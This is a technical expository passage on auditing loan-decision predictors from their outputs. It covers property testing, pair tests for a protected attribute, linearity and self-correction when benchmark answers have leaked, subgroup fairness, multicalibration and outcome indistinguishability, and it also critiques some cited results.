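Talwar concedes that the impossibility proof assumes a very adversarial learner, and real developers may not build predictors to deceive a particular test. The evidence from image classifiers is milder, but it concerns benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, not benchmarks that had leaked into the training data. In the work Talwar cites, the classifiers did noticeably worse on fresh images than on the old benchmarks, but their ranking stayed largely the same. Some read this as evidence that the reuse had not led to overfitting, and attribute the drop to differences between the old and new images. Talwar considers the risk much larger for language models trained on the whole internet. A stable ranking helps someone choose between models, but an auditor with a fixed threshold needs to know how well the model performs.

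For rule P, a leak does little harm as long as the auditor can still obtain new applications and run the predictor on them. The auditor can tell from the rule alone which outputs are wrong, without knowing who would have repaid. Criteria such as accuracy depend on the correct answers, so new applications without answers are not enough to check them. If the leaked answers fit two different rules about who repays, a learner can adopt either one, and the auditor cannot tell from any number of further outputs whether it adopted the right one. Once there are enough answers to determine which rule is right, a technique called self-correction can, for some classes of functions, use chosen queries in place of fresh answers.

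## Approving from chosen queries

For rule R, choosing the inputs gives an auditor far more pairs from the same number of outputs. A random sample of 10,000 rows from the loan table contains only about 48 complete pairs, but running the predictor on 5,000 random applicants, and then again with each applicant's protected fact flipped, gives 5,000 pairs.

Suppose h is ε-far from every function that satisfies R. Changing only the less probable row of each disagreeing pair would repair h, so an applicant drawn from D belongs to a disagreeing pair with probability above 2ε. Querying both rows of that pair exposes the breach. For ε = 1/1,000, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching h with 1,497 pairs, or 2,994 queries. An auditor who instead queries random rows from a uniform D needs about 56,000 rows for the same chance when each applicant has 20 facts, and about 57 million when each has 40.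 The number of chosen pairs is 1,497 in both cases.

The auditor can also check several facts at once, such as five that might all stand in for ethnicity. In *Efficiently Testing Sparse GF(2) Polynomials*, Diakonikolas, Lee and colleagues (2008) describe a two-query test for this, which they credit to Fischer and colleagues. The auditor draws the other 15 facts at random, draws the five suspect facts twice, independently, and compares the two outputs. If D is uniform, the outputs differ with probability at least equal to the distance from h to the nearest function that ignores all five facts. For a single fact, flipping it is twice as likely to make the outputs differ, because a redrawn fact stays the same half the time.

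Some of these files, such as one for a man on maternity leave, will not describe any real person. Rule R as written still covers them. An auditor who cares only about realistic applicants has to narrow the rule before leaving out pairs that include them.

### Property testing and the gap it leaves

The general theory of such tests is called property testing. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, in *Property Testing and its connection to Learning and Approximation* (1998), ask how to determine whether a function has a property or is ε-far from every function that has it. The algorithm receives the function's outputs on a random sample of inputs and, in some versions, on inputs it chooses. Bshouty and Haddad, in *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026), give the usual requirement that a test approve a member of A and reject a function that is ε-far from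 A, each with probability at least 2/3. An auditor who wants to raise these probabilities to 95% can run the test 25 times and follow the majority. The pair test for rule R exceeds the first part of the requirement, because it never rejects a predictor that complies.

The definition sets no requirement for functions that lie outside A but within ε of it, because a few queries would almost always miss a single wrong row. An approval therefore supports only the claim that h is probably within ε of some acceptable function. If D is uniform and ε = 1/1,000, an approved h could still have about 1,000 wrong rows, and they could all concern the same kind of applicant. The verdict on a predictor outside A but within ε of it may also change from one run of the test to the next, but if the pair test rejects such a predictor, the auditor has a counterexample.

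Learned predictors seldom satisfy a rule exactly, so an auditor may also want a guarantee for those that come close. Tolerant testing approves every predictor within ε₁ of A and rejects every predictor farther than ε₂ from A. This is easy for rule R under a uniform D, because the distance is half the share of disagreeing pairs, which the auditor can estimate from a random sample of pairs.

For other criteria, tolerant testing takes much more computation. Suppose the lender promises that h is a scorecard, which adds up points for numerical facts such as income and debt and grants the loan if the total is above a threshold. *Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (Ferreira Pinto, Palit and Raskhodnikova, 2026) studies this class, called halfspaces, for arbitrary distributions. With the number of facts held constant, ordinary testing takes about 1/ε queries and tolerant testing about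 1/ε². The gap in computing time is much larger. An ordinary test can use linear programming, which is fast, but a tolerant test has to find the scorecard that best fits the observed outputs, and the fastest known method takes about (1/ε)^d steps for d facts. With ten facts and ε = 0.01, that is 10^20 steps, leaving constants aside. The paper shows that no algorithm can take far fewer than 10^12 steps if a standard conjecture about finding numbers that sum to zero is true.

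### The linearity test

Rule R constrains each pair of rows separately. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld devised a test for linearity, which constrains the whole table together. Here 1 means "grant", 0 means "refuse", and addition is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. A function is linear if it outputs 1 exactly when an odd number of the facts in some fixed set S are true. Lenders don't need linear predictors, but the test is a clear example of how a few queries can check a global property. One round works as follows.

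1. Draw two inputs x and y uniformly and independently.
2. Form x + y, the input in which a fact is true if it is true in exactly one of x and y.
3. Query h on all three inputs.
4. Reject if h(x) + h(y) ≠ h(x + y).

A linear function passes every round. If h is ε-far from all linear functions, each round rejects it with probability above ε. With ε = 0.05, it passes all 60 rounds with probability at most 0.95^60, or 4.6%. For those 60 rounds, the auditor uses 180 queries on a table of 1,048,576 rows.

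The proof is short and uses numbers that return later in another audit. Recode the outputs 0 and 1 as +1 and −1. For each set S, let χ_S be the linear function for S, and let ĥ(S) be the average of h(x)χ_S(x) over the table. This is the Fourier coefficient of h at S, and it equals 1 − 2·dist(h, χ_S). The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1. A round passes when h(x)h(y)h(x + y) = 1, which happens with probability

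1/2 + 1/2 Σ ĥ(S)³.

The sum of the cubes is at most the largest coefficient times the sum of the squares. The squares sum to 1, so the sum of the cubes is at most the largest coefficient. That coefficient is 1 − 2·dist(h, A), where A is the set of linear functions. A round therefore passes with probability at most 1 − dist(h, A).

For a table over 20 facts, however, the auditor can use fewer queries by learning the function. If h is linear, querying the 20 inputs in which exactly one fact is true reveals which facts belong to S. The auditor then compares h with the linear function defined by those facts on 60 random inputs, which brings the total to 80 queries with the same guarantee. The linearity test takes 180 queries regardless of the number of facts, so it needs fewer queries than learning only above 120 facts. With 1,000 facts, learning takes 1,000 queries plus the 60 checks. A few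 hundred random inputs would be useless in that case, because some linear function almost certainly fits them whatever the outputs are.

### Self-correction

If h has passed the linearity test, it is probably close to a linear function g, and the auditor can compute g without knowing S. For any input x, the auditor draws a random y and adds h(x + y) to h(y). If both outputs agree with g, the sum is g(x). The inputs x + y and y are each uniformly distributed, so if h differs from g on at most 5% of inputs, the sum is wrong at most 10% of the time. The majority of five such sums, which take ten queries, is wrong less than 1% of the time. This holds for every x, including those on which h differs from g. An owner could deploy this corrected version in place of h, and it would behave almost exactly like a linear function.

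Talwar uses self-correction to evaluate a predictor h when the test answers have leaked. The auditor has the leaked examples, can draw fresh inputs without answers, and can query h anywhere. Suppose the correct rule is known to be linear. Checking that h gets the leaked examples right and is close to a linear function is not enough, because h could match the leaked answers and follow a different linear function, c′, everywhere else. It would then pass both checks and be wrong about half the time.

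The corrector exposes this because, to evaluate a leaked input x, it queries h on y and x + y, which almost certainly lie outside the leaked set, so the memorised answers have no effect. The corrected outputs match c′ and disagree with about half of the leaked answers. In general, the auditor measures how often the corrected function g errs on the leaked examples and how often h differs from g on fresh inputs. Apart from sampling error, the error rate of h is at most the sum of these two rates.

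For linear functions of d facts, Talwar's method needs about d/α² leaked examples and as many fresh inputs to reach an accuracy of α, ignoring logarithmic factors. The facts must be independent, and each must be true with probability between 1/10 and 9/10. The method still works when a fraction α of the leaked answers are wrong, even though researchers believe that learning the rule is computationally hard in that case. A similar result covers rules that depend on only k of the d facts. These results all require the correct rule to belong to a class with a known self-corrector, and loan repayment does not follow an exact algebraic rule. Talwar loosely compares self-correction to the existing practice of shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions before giving them to a language model.

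### Testing by learning

Learning and then comparing works far beyond linear functions, an observation that Diakonikolas and colleagues credit to Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron. The auditor runs a proper learner, which is a learning algorithm that always outputs a member of A, to look for a function g within ε/2 of h, and then compares g with h on fresh random inputs. If h is in A, the two differ on at most ε/2 of inputs. If h is ε-far from A, any g the learner can output differs from h on more than ε of inputs. A number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε is enough to tell these cases apart. The learner must be proper because an improper one might return a function outside A that is close to h even when h is ε-far from A.

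The drawback is the number of queries the learner needs. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that, for virtually every interesting class of functions on n facts, proper learning takes a number of examples that grows at least as fast as log n, because the learner has to identify which facts matter. A tester does not have to identify them. It can divide the facts at random into a moderate number of blocks, use the two-query test for groups of facts to find the blocks that affect the output, and then treat each block as a single fact. The number of queries then depends on how complicated the functions in A are, not on n.

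This lets an auditor test some useful criteria with few queries. For example, a regulator might require that h use at most k of the thousands of facts in a file. Bshouty and Haddad test this with on the order of k·2^k + 1/ε queries, however many facts the file contains. For small ε the 1/ε term dominates, and every tester needs at least a constant multiple of 1/ε queries. Bshouty and Haddad's result extends to decision trees of limited size, so it also covers the requirement that some tree with at most eight leaves computes h.

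Such a tree uses at most seven facts, but the auditor cannot identify one just by testing whether the predictor depends on at most seven facts. A linear function of seven facts would pass that test but needs a tree with 128 leaves. Bshouty and Haddad point out that a tester for a class does not automatically work for its subclasses or for larger classes, so an auditor who tightens or relaxes a criterion needs a new test. A test that uses few queries may also still be slow. Ferreira Pinto and colleagues cite a proof that testing for small decision trees under an arbitrary distribution is NP-hard, although the sample it requires is modest.

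### Monotonicity, and sets that no few queries can test

Monotonicity, required here for all 20 facts, falls between these cases. The natural test is to pick an applicant and a fact at random, then compare the outputs with that fact set to its worse value and to its better value. How often does this test find a violation?

A non-monotone h can be repaired one fact at a time, by swapping the two outputs in every pair that violates the rule for that fact. These swaps never increase the number of violations for any other fact, so the table is monotone once all 20 facts have been handled. The repair changes at most two rows for each pair that violated the rule at the start. So if h is ε-far from monotone under a uniform D, at least a fraction ε/20 of all pairs violate the rule. With ε = 0.05, the auditor needs 1,197 pairs for a 95% chance of finding a counterexample, compared with 29 for rule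 R. With better tests, the number of queries grows only as about the square root of the number of facts. For an arbitrary ranking of applicants, in which some may not be comparable, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues cite a test whose queries grow as the square root of the number of rows, which for the loan table is about 1,000, times a constant.

A counting argument proves that other acceptable sets cannot be tested with few queries. One such set is built from 524,288 random checks, each of which requires an even number of grants among a random half of the rows. The set, A, contains the tables that satisfy every check, about 2^524,288 of them. Adding two checks gives another valid check, on the rows that appear in exactly one of the two, and combining any number of checks this way gives about 2^524,288 combinations. Each combination covers a random half of the table, and counting the small sets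 of rows shows that almost certainly none covers fewer than 104,000 rows.

Suppose the auditor is given either a random member of A or a table of coin flips. Until the auditor has queried every row of some combination, the member's outputs are exactly as random as coin flips, however the auditor picks the queries. The coin-flip table is almost certainly 0.05-far from A, because fewer than one table in 2^220,000 lies within that distance. The auditor must therefore approve the member and reject the coin-flip table, but cannot tell them apart with 100,000 queries, nearly a tenth of the table. The number of queries needed grows in proportion to the size of the domain.

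Nobody would write such a criterion into law, but Ferreira Pinto and colleagues use a set with the same defect in which every clause concerns only three rows. Although three outputs can prove a breach, testing for one without the owner's help still takes a number of queries proportional to the size of the table.

### Audits that use the predictor's explanations

For learned models, the auditor often knows the hypothesis class and can ask for more than outputs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies rule R in this setting. The auditor must reject with probability at least 1 − δ if more than a share ε of the pairs disagree, and must never reject if none do. Querying random pairs achieves this for any predictor with on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/δ) queries.

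Knowing which class of functions h belongs to can help. If some algorithm learns any function in the class exactly with T queries, then T queries are enough for the audit, because the auditor can compute the share of disagreeing pairs from the learned function. The audit may take fewer queries than learning, since the auditor can stop as soon as every function in the class that still fits the outputs would get the same verdict. However, this approach can fail if h is not in the assumed class. If h is a scorecard with a hidden exception for a few applicants, the auditor may learn the scorecard, find it compliant and never query the exception. Comparing h with the learned function on random inputs, as in testing by learning, limits how many applicants the exception can affect.

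Yadav and colleagues then ask how many queries an explanation saves, and find that the number varies widely. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input on which the decision changes. For a scorecard over continuous inputs, the step to that input is proportional to the weights, so a single query shows whether the protected fact has a nonzero weight. Learning the weights from outputs alone takes on the order of d·log(1/ε) queries. The single query is enough only if the explanation can change the protected fact by a fraction. If the fact can only be yes or no, the nearest real applicant may differ only in income, and the auditor learns nothing about the protected fact.

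Another kind of explanation, the anchor, gives a region around the input in which the decision stays (nearly) the same. In the worst case, this region contains only inputs whose outputs the auditor could already infer, so the anchor saves no queries. On the Adult income data, typical anchors cut the number of queries needed to learn a linear model by more than half.

For decision trees, the explanation is the path from the root to the leaf. The auditor follows paths, alters facts to reach new branches and rejects the tree when the protected fact appears. On a tree of 1,158 nodes trained on the Adult data, the auditor needed 10 queries on average, against 160 for random testing. On a credit-default tree of 1,030 nodes, it needed 54, against 905. Every tree in the experiment broke the rule, so these figures show only how many queries a rejection takes. To approve a tree that never uses the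 protected fact, the auditor may have to visit the whole tree, and the bound on queries is of the order of the number of nodes. The auditor would also reject a tree that splits on the protected fact but gives the same answer on both sides, although such a tree satisfies rule R.

All of this assumes that the owner answers honestly with the deployed predictor. The owner's explanations could also be false. Verifying an anchor's claimed precision to within Δ takes about 1/Δ² samples, whereas the auditor can test the rule itself at ε = Δ with about 1/Δ random pairs. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who suspects false anchors should ignore them.

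### Estimating averages from Fourier coefficients

A learned copy of h is a poor basis for checking criteria on averages. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2025), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, show that the error in the estimated gap between two groups can be as large as the copy's error rate divided by the share of the smaller group. If that group makes up 10% of applicants, an auditor who wants to estimate the gap to within 5 percentage points needs a copy that is right on 99.5% of inputs. They propose estimating only the large Fourier coefficients of h instead.

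The loan table has 1,048,576 coefficients, one for each set of facts. To find the large ones, the auditor uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which starts with all the sets in one bucket. It splits the bucket into the sets that contain the first fact and those that do not, and uses queries to estimate the sum of the squared coefficients in each half. It discards any half whose sum falls below a threshold, splits the rest by the second fact, and so on. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so with a threshold of 0.01 at most 100 buckets remain after each split, and 20 splits isolate the large coefficients.

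Ajarra and colleagues use these coefficients to compute a predictor's robustness, the probability that random flips in the input change the output. If each fact flips with probability (1 − ρ)/2, the output changes with probability (1 − Σ ρ^|S| ĥ(S)²)/2, where |S| is the number of facts in S. They mistakenly give the sum itself, Σ ρ^|S| ĥ(S)², as the probability. For a predictor that refuses everybody, ĥ(∅)² = 1 and all other coefficients are zero, so their formula gives 1 even though the output never changes.

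Similar caution applies to the bounds. Ajarra and colleagues claim that about 1/ε queries are enough to estimate robustness to within ε, and about 1/ε² for the gap between groups. The 1/ε² rate is no better than what Hoeffding's inequality gives for a random sample. The 1/ε rate cannot hold for every predictor. Suppose h agrees with the income fact in each row independently, with a probability near 3/4. Each output is then the toss of a biased coin, and the robustness of h depends on the bias. Estimating that bias to within ε takes about 1/ε² tosses.

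In experiments on three datasets and three types of model, the Fourier auditor had the smallest error in estimating the group gap in all nine combinations. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, its average error was 0.006, compared with 0.077 for uniform sampling and 0.312 for an earlier method that learns the model first. For two of the three model types, the reported results are identical on two datasets, which looks like a copying error.

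The baseline's error is also suspiciously large. With 1,000 samples and ρ = 0.30, uniform sampling missed the true robustness by 0.333 and the Fourier auditor by 0.078. Sampling error alone would typically be at most about 0.02 for uniform sampling. The baseline drew its inputs from the space of possible features, while the true value came from the dataset, so the baseline was probably estimating robustness on a different distribution. The experiments therefore do not show that chosen queries are more accurate than a random sample of the same size from D.

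## Searching for a group or a test that the predictor fails

An auditor who already knows to compare women with men can measure the gap in one comparison, but a predictor can pass that comparison and still fail a narrower group. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which race and gender are independent and each is evenly split. If a lender grants loans only to black men and white women, half of each gender and half of each race get a loan, but no black women or white men do.

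*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) recalls *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. The court would not let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, and the judge worried that protected classes would proliferate. The number of possible groups does grow quickly. A group's definition can require each yes/no fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so 20 facts define 3^20 groups, about 3.5 billion.

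### Criteria that cover a family of groups

Kearns and colleagues let the auditor fix a family of groups, each described by a rule g with g(x) = 1 for members. A predictor satisfies subgroup fairness at level γ if, for every g in the family,

Pr[g(x) = 1] · |Pr[h(x) = 1 | g(x) = 1] − Pr[h(x) = 1]| ≤ γ,

where h(x) = 1 means "grant". For black women in the example, the left side is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The first factor gives small groups more leeway, because a sample says little about them. At γ = 0.01, the loan rate of a group that makes up 2% of applicants may be off by 50 percentage points. A second version of the criterion compares false-positive rates, by applying the same formula only to people whose true label is negative.

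The family cannot contain every possible group, because the auditor could then define a group afterwards as the people the predictor misclassified, and any imperfect predictor would be unfair to that group.

Other criteria apply to predictors that output probabilities. Suppose h(x) is now the predicted probability that applicant x will repay, and y is 1 if they do and 0 if not. The predictor is calibrated on a group S if, for every value v that it outputs,

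E[y | x in S, h(x) = v] = v.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) calls a predictor α-multicalibrated on a family of groups if it is calibrated to within α on every group in the family, after leaving out at most a fraction α of each group.

Take 1,000 applicants and a predictor that outputs 0.8 for all of them.

| Applicants | Number | Repay |
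|---|---|---|
| Neither self-employed nor under 30 | 400 | 380 |
| Self-employed only | 200 | 150 |
| Under 30 only | 200 | 150 |
| Both | 200 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 |

The predictor is perfectly calibrated overall, since 80% repay. But only 270 of the 400 self-employed applicants (67.5%) repay, and the under-30s repay at the same rate. The prediction is 12.5 points too high for both groups.

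Because the groups overlap, the owner cannot repair them separately. Lowering the prediction by 12.5 points for the self-employed leaves the average for the under-30s 6.25 points too high. Lowering the prediction for the under-30s by 6.25 points then makes the average for the self-employed 3.125 points too low. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that repeating such corrections still brings the average for every sufficiently large group close to its true rate. If a group contains at least a share γ of the population and its average prediction is off by more than α, correcting it reduces the mean squared distance to the true probabilities by more than α²γ. If every prediction starts at 1/2, that distance is at most 1/4 initially, so with exact averages there can be at most 1/(4α²γ) corrections. In the example, if the family consists of everybody, the self-employed and the under-30s, the predictions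 converge to 94.3% for applicants in neither group (true rate 95%), 76.4% for those in exactly one (75%) and 58.6% for those in both (60%).

Each correction makes the predictor more accurate, so a lender has little reason to resist a demand for multicalibration. A demand for equal false-positive rates, however, can conflict with calibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a 0.8 probability of rain on each of ten days in one city and 0.2 on each of ten days in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts are calibrated, but the false-positive rates differ, because on dry days the forecast was 0.8 in the first city and 0.2 in the second. Except in degenerate cases, no predictor can satisfy both criteria, so the auditor has to choose between them.

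### Why finding a bad group amounts to learning

The auditor searches for a counterexample, a group on which h fails. Once someone names such a group, anyone can confirm the failure by estimating a few averages on fresh data.

The search needs little extra data. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 random applicants are enough to estimate the share who belong to one given group and get a loan to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. About 128,000 are enough for all 3.5 billion groups that 20 facts define, because the number of applicants needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. With 40 facts, about 238,000 are enough. The computation grows much faster. A computer that checked a billion groups per second would finish in 3.5 seconds with 20 facts but need 385 years with 40.

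A cleverer algorithm might avoid checking the groups one by one. Whether one exists depends on a problem called weak agnostic learning, in which a learner gets labelled examples and a family of rules. If some rule in the family predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin flip, the learner must find a rule that also does better than a coin flip, though perhaps by a smaller margin. "Agnostic" means that the labels need not follow any rule in the family exactly.

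Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing for subgroup fairness is equivalent to this problem. Suppose h grants half of all loans, and consider a group that makes up a share α of applicants and has a loan rate of 1/2 + β. Use membership to guess the decision, "grant" for members and "refuse" for everyone else. The guess is right for members who got the loan and for non-members who did not, so its accuracy is

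α(1/2 + β) + [1/2 − α(1/2 − β)] = 1/2 + 2αβ.

If β is negative, the opposite guess works equally well. So a group with a disparity of γ is equivalent to a rule that beats the coin by 2γ. An auditor with a good learning algorithm can therefore find an unfair group by labeling each applicant with h's decision and running the algorithm on those labels. The argument also works in reverse, because someone with a hard learning problem and balanced labels could present the labels as a predictor's decisions, and any unfair group the auditor found would predict those labels better than chance.

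If h grants a share b of loans and b is not one half, the accuracy is 1 − b + α(2b − 1) + 2αβ, which also depends on the group's size. Hsu and colleagues therefore search among groups of one size at a time.

For multicalibration, the errors y − h(x) replace the decisions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a weak agnostic learner can be used to build a multicalibrated predictor efficiently, and that an efficient method of building one would also give a weak agnostic learner. The learner may return a rule outside the auditor's family. Such a rule does not define a group that the criterion covers, but the owner can still use it to improve the predictor.

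Because agnostic learning is hard, Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time auditor works for every predictor and every distribution, even if the groups are defined only by combinations of yes/no facts or by scorecards. This is a worst-case result, and a particular lender's predictor may be easy to audit. The result also assumes that the auditor sees only random samples, and choosing the queries can help with some families of groups. Few regulators care about groups of the form "an odd number of these facts are true", for example, but if D is uniform, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm uses chosen queries to find every such group whose loan rate deviates noticeably. Researchers believe that the same search is intractable from random samples.

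Hsu and colleagues show that the search can be hard even when the data are not contrived. They consider facts that are continuous and follow a normal distribution, with groups defined by scorecards. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time auditor can guarantee anything useful in this setting, even if it only has to say whether an unfair group exists, without naming it. They do give an algorithm for scorecards whose threshold lies exactly at the average, so that every group contains half the population. Its running time is polynomial for any fixed accuracy, but the degree of the polynomial can grow as the accuracy improves. The auditor can check whether the data have the properties the algorithm needs, but a file of yes/no facts does not follow a normal distribution.

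### What auditors do in practice

Kearns and colleagues expect the search to be easier in practice than in their theorem, because standard learning methods often succeed on problems that are hard in the worst case. They used linear regression to search a dataset on communities and crime for unfairly treated groups, among all the groups that a scorecard over 18 protected attributes can define. Predictors trained by standard methods had violations like the one in the race and gender example. When the researchers used the regression as the auditor during training, they obtained predictors with approximately equal false-positive rates across these groups and error rates still low enough to be useful.

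But the regression can miss obvious groups. In the race and gender example, a linear regression of the loan decision on the two facts gives both a coefficient of zero, since neither fact alone predicts the decision. The auditor would find nothing, even though a scorecard that adds one point for each fact picks out black women. Adding the product of the two facts to the regression would expose this pattern, but not a similar one that involves three facts. Hsu and colleagues note that such heuristics offer no guarantee even in principle. They also warn against treating the predictor as proven fair when an integer-programming solver reports "no solution", because fast solvers use numerical and pruning shortcuts that can make this answer wrong.

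A heuristic is therefore much better suited to rejecting a predictor than to approving it. If the heuristic finds no unfair group, one may still exist. Calibration is also harder to check because a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

An auditor who only needs to check a short list of groups can skip the search. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) divide applicants into k disjoint groups by a protected attribute and estimate the largest difference in loan rates between any two. The auditor chooses which inputs to query from a pool of realistic ones. The auditor learns how h's outputs compare across groups, which Ajarra and Basu call a bias probe, rather than learning a copy of h.

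The number of queries depends on two measures of how complicated the possible comparisons are. The inter-group star number, s, measures how far single comparisons between members of different groups can vary independently of the rest. The Daniely–Shwartz dimension, DS, extends a standard measure of complexity to more than two labels. For accuracy ε and failure probability δ, every auditor needs at least on the order of

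max{ (1 − 2δ)/(1 − δ) · min(s, ⌊1/(2ε)⌋), (1 − 2ε − 2δ(1 − ε)) · DS }

queries. Let n = (DS + ln(4/δ))/ε, rounded up, and let m be the smaller of s and n. The algorithm of Ajarra and Basu needs at most on the order of

min{ n, 1.72 · m · ln(en/m) + ln(2/δ) + 1 }

queries, and they give a third bound that is sometimes smaller. With s = 10, DS = 5, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, leaving constants aside, the lower bound is about 9, the upper bound about 100, and n is 939. If s is very large, the lower bound rises to about 1/(2ε) and the upper bound to n, so choosing the queries cleverly saves much less.

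These bounds hold only if h comes from a known hypothesis class, so a hidden exception can again defeat the audit. Ajarra and Basu consider an owner who falsifies answers when the auditor's estimate starts to reveal a disparity. A modified algorithm can handle this, though less efficiently, if each comparison is false with probability below one half, but an owner who lies more often can still mislead the auditor.

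### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

A predictor that outputs probabilities can also generate outcomes. For each applicant, the auditor flips a coin that lands on "repays" with probability h(x). Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask whether anyone could tell these simulated outcomes from real ones. Let y be the real outcome, ỹ the simulated one, and T a test, meaning a program that outputs 0 or 1. The predictor satisfies the criterion for a family of tests if, for every T in the family,

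|Pr[T(x, y) = 1] − Pr[T(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Neither output of T counts as a pass. Only the difference between the two probabilities matters.

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to h. At the lowest level, the test receives only the applicant's file and an outcome. For the 1,000 applicants above, let the test T output 1 if the applicant is self-employed and repays. T outputs 1 for 27% of the real cases and 32% of the simulated ones. The difference of 5 points is the group's share of applicants, 40%, times the error of 12.5 points in the group's average prediction. Passing all tests of this form roughly means that the average prediction is right on every group, a property called multi-accuracy.

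With sample access, the test also receives h(x). Suppose every member of some group has a 50% chance of repaying, and the predictor outputs 0 for half of them and 1 for the other half, with no pattern that the tests can detect from the files. The group's average prediction is right, but a test that outputs 1 when the prediction is 1 and the applicant repays will output 1 for 25% of the group in reality and 50% in the simulation. Dwork and colleagues prove that passing the tests at this level is equivalent to multicalibration, for closely related families of tests and groups.

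With oracle access, the test can also query h on other inputs. It might flip the applicant's protected fact, query h again, and output 1 if the score rises and the applicant repays. This checks whether the scores are right for people who would have scored higher with the fact flipped. It does not enforce rule R, since scores can differ within a pair and still be right. Oracle access helps because the test can choose its queries after seeing the applicant. If the auditor instead makes all the extra queries beforehand and keeps a summary of t bits, 2^t ordinary sample-access tests, one for each possible summary, can replace the oracle-access test.

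At the highest level, the test receives the code of h, which helps only as far as a program can analyse code. The table gives the size of a predictor guaranteed to exist at each level, where s is the size of the tests, q is the number of queries they make and d is the number of facts. At the code level, the size of the tests may grow as a fixed polynomial in d and the length of the code.

| Access | What the test receives besides x and an outcome | Size of predictor that suffices |
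|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | O(s/ε²) |
| Sample | h(x) | O(s/ε²) |
| Oracle | Answers to q queries | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code | The code of h | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

None of these sizes depends on how complicated the real process is. To construct the predictor, Dwork and colleagues start with any candidate, look for a test that it fails, use that test to correct it, and repeat for about 1/ε² rounds. With sample access, each round adds one more test to the program. With oracle access, the added test queries the old predictor q times, and each query needs its own copy of that predictor. For q = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, 100 rounds produce a predictor of size 100 · s with sample access and 10^100 · s with oracle access.

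Some of this growth is unavoidable. The proof uses the problem of counting cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all joined to each other. The number of four-point cliques that contain a given point equals the number of triangles among its neighbours. So a test can query a predictor for triangle counts and use them to check its four-point counts, then use those to check its five-point counts, and so on, without counting the larger cliques itself. The full proof also handles predictors that are wrong on a few inputs. Researchers believe that counting cliques of r points in a network of n points takes about n^(cr) steps for some constant c. If so, there are tests that take only about n³ steps and n queries each, yet no predictor much faster than n^(cr) passes them all at ε = 1/(100r).

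Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should have at least query access, because it lets them run stronger tests with the same computing power. The argument is sound, but the same theorem implies that if the criterion includes every efficient test with oracle access, there may be no predictor that satisfies it and is fast enough to use. A predictor can also pass without its probabilities being true. If half of all applicants default and no efficient test can tell future defaulters from the rest, a predictor that outputs 0.5 for everybody passes, even if each applicant's outcome was already settled.

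### How many outcomes multicalibration takes

Real outcomes are often the scarce resource, since a lender may wait years for each. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, measures the error of a predictor as

max over g of Σ_v |E[g(x) · 1{h(x) = v} · (v − y)]|,

where g(x) is 1 for members of a group and −1 for everyone else, and 1{h(x) = v} is 1 if h outputs v and 0 otherwise. Work by Collina and colleagues and by Noarov and Roth, also from 2026, had established that learning a predictor with error at most ε takes about 1/ε³ outcomes for a finite family, apart from a term for the size of the family. Their algorithms go through the groups one by one, which is impossible for large families.

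Okoroafor instead assumes a subroutine that finds the group that best fits any weighted set of labels. This is an agnostic learning problem, so the assumption sets aside the hardness described above. Let V be the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its groups can split in every possible way. Okoroafor's algorithm uses about V/ε³ outcomes, whereas earlier algorithms of this type needed at least 1/ε⁷. An algorithm with unlimited computing time needs only about 1/ε³ + V/ε². For ε = 0.01 and V = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, Okoroafor's algorithm uses a billion outcomes and the unlimited one 11 million. The gap comes from relying on the subroutine. When V lies between about 1/ε and a fixed power of 1/ε, no algorithm that accesses the family only through a polynomial number of calls can use much fewer than V/ε³ outcomes.

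Checking a finished predictor can be harder than training one. A group's scores may be too high among people scored 0.3 and too low among those scored 0.6, so the auditor has to find the group and the direction of the error at each score together. If h uses m different scores, there are 2^m combinations of directions, and Okoroafor's exact method calls the subroutine once for each. A predictor that outputs whole percentages has 101 scores and would need 2.5 × 10^30 calls. Okoroafor proves that, under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time method can approximate the error to within a small constant factor for every family, although the subroutine may be fast. With fewer than 4m calls (404 in this example), the auditor can estimate the error to within a factor of √m (about 10), plus a small additive error.

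The swap error is a stricter criterion but is easier to check. It lets the auditor choose a different group for each score, so the auditor can handle the scores separately and needs only 2m calls, or 202. It requires more data, about mV/ε² outcomes compared with (V + m)/ε² for the ordinary error. For scorecards over 20 facts, where V = 21, and ε = 0.1, that is about 212,000 outcomes compared with 12,200, ignoring constants and logarithms. An auditor can safely approve a predictor with a small swap error, because its ordinary error is also small. But the swap error can be as much as m times the ordinary error, so some predictors rejected for their swap error would have met the original criterion.

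## What outputs cannot settle

Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 pairs from each of three lenders for rule R and finds no disagreement. The first lender's predictor breaks the rule on a single pair that the auditor did not query. The second lender's software follows the rule for requests from the auditor's account but breaks it for customers. The third lender's predictor satisfies the rule on every pair, for everyone, but its program reads the protected fact, which the law may forbid.

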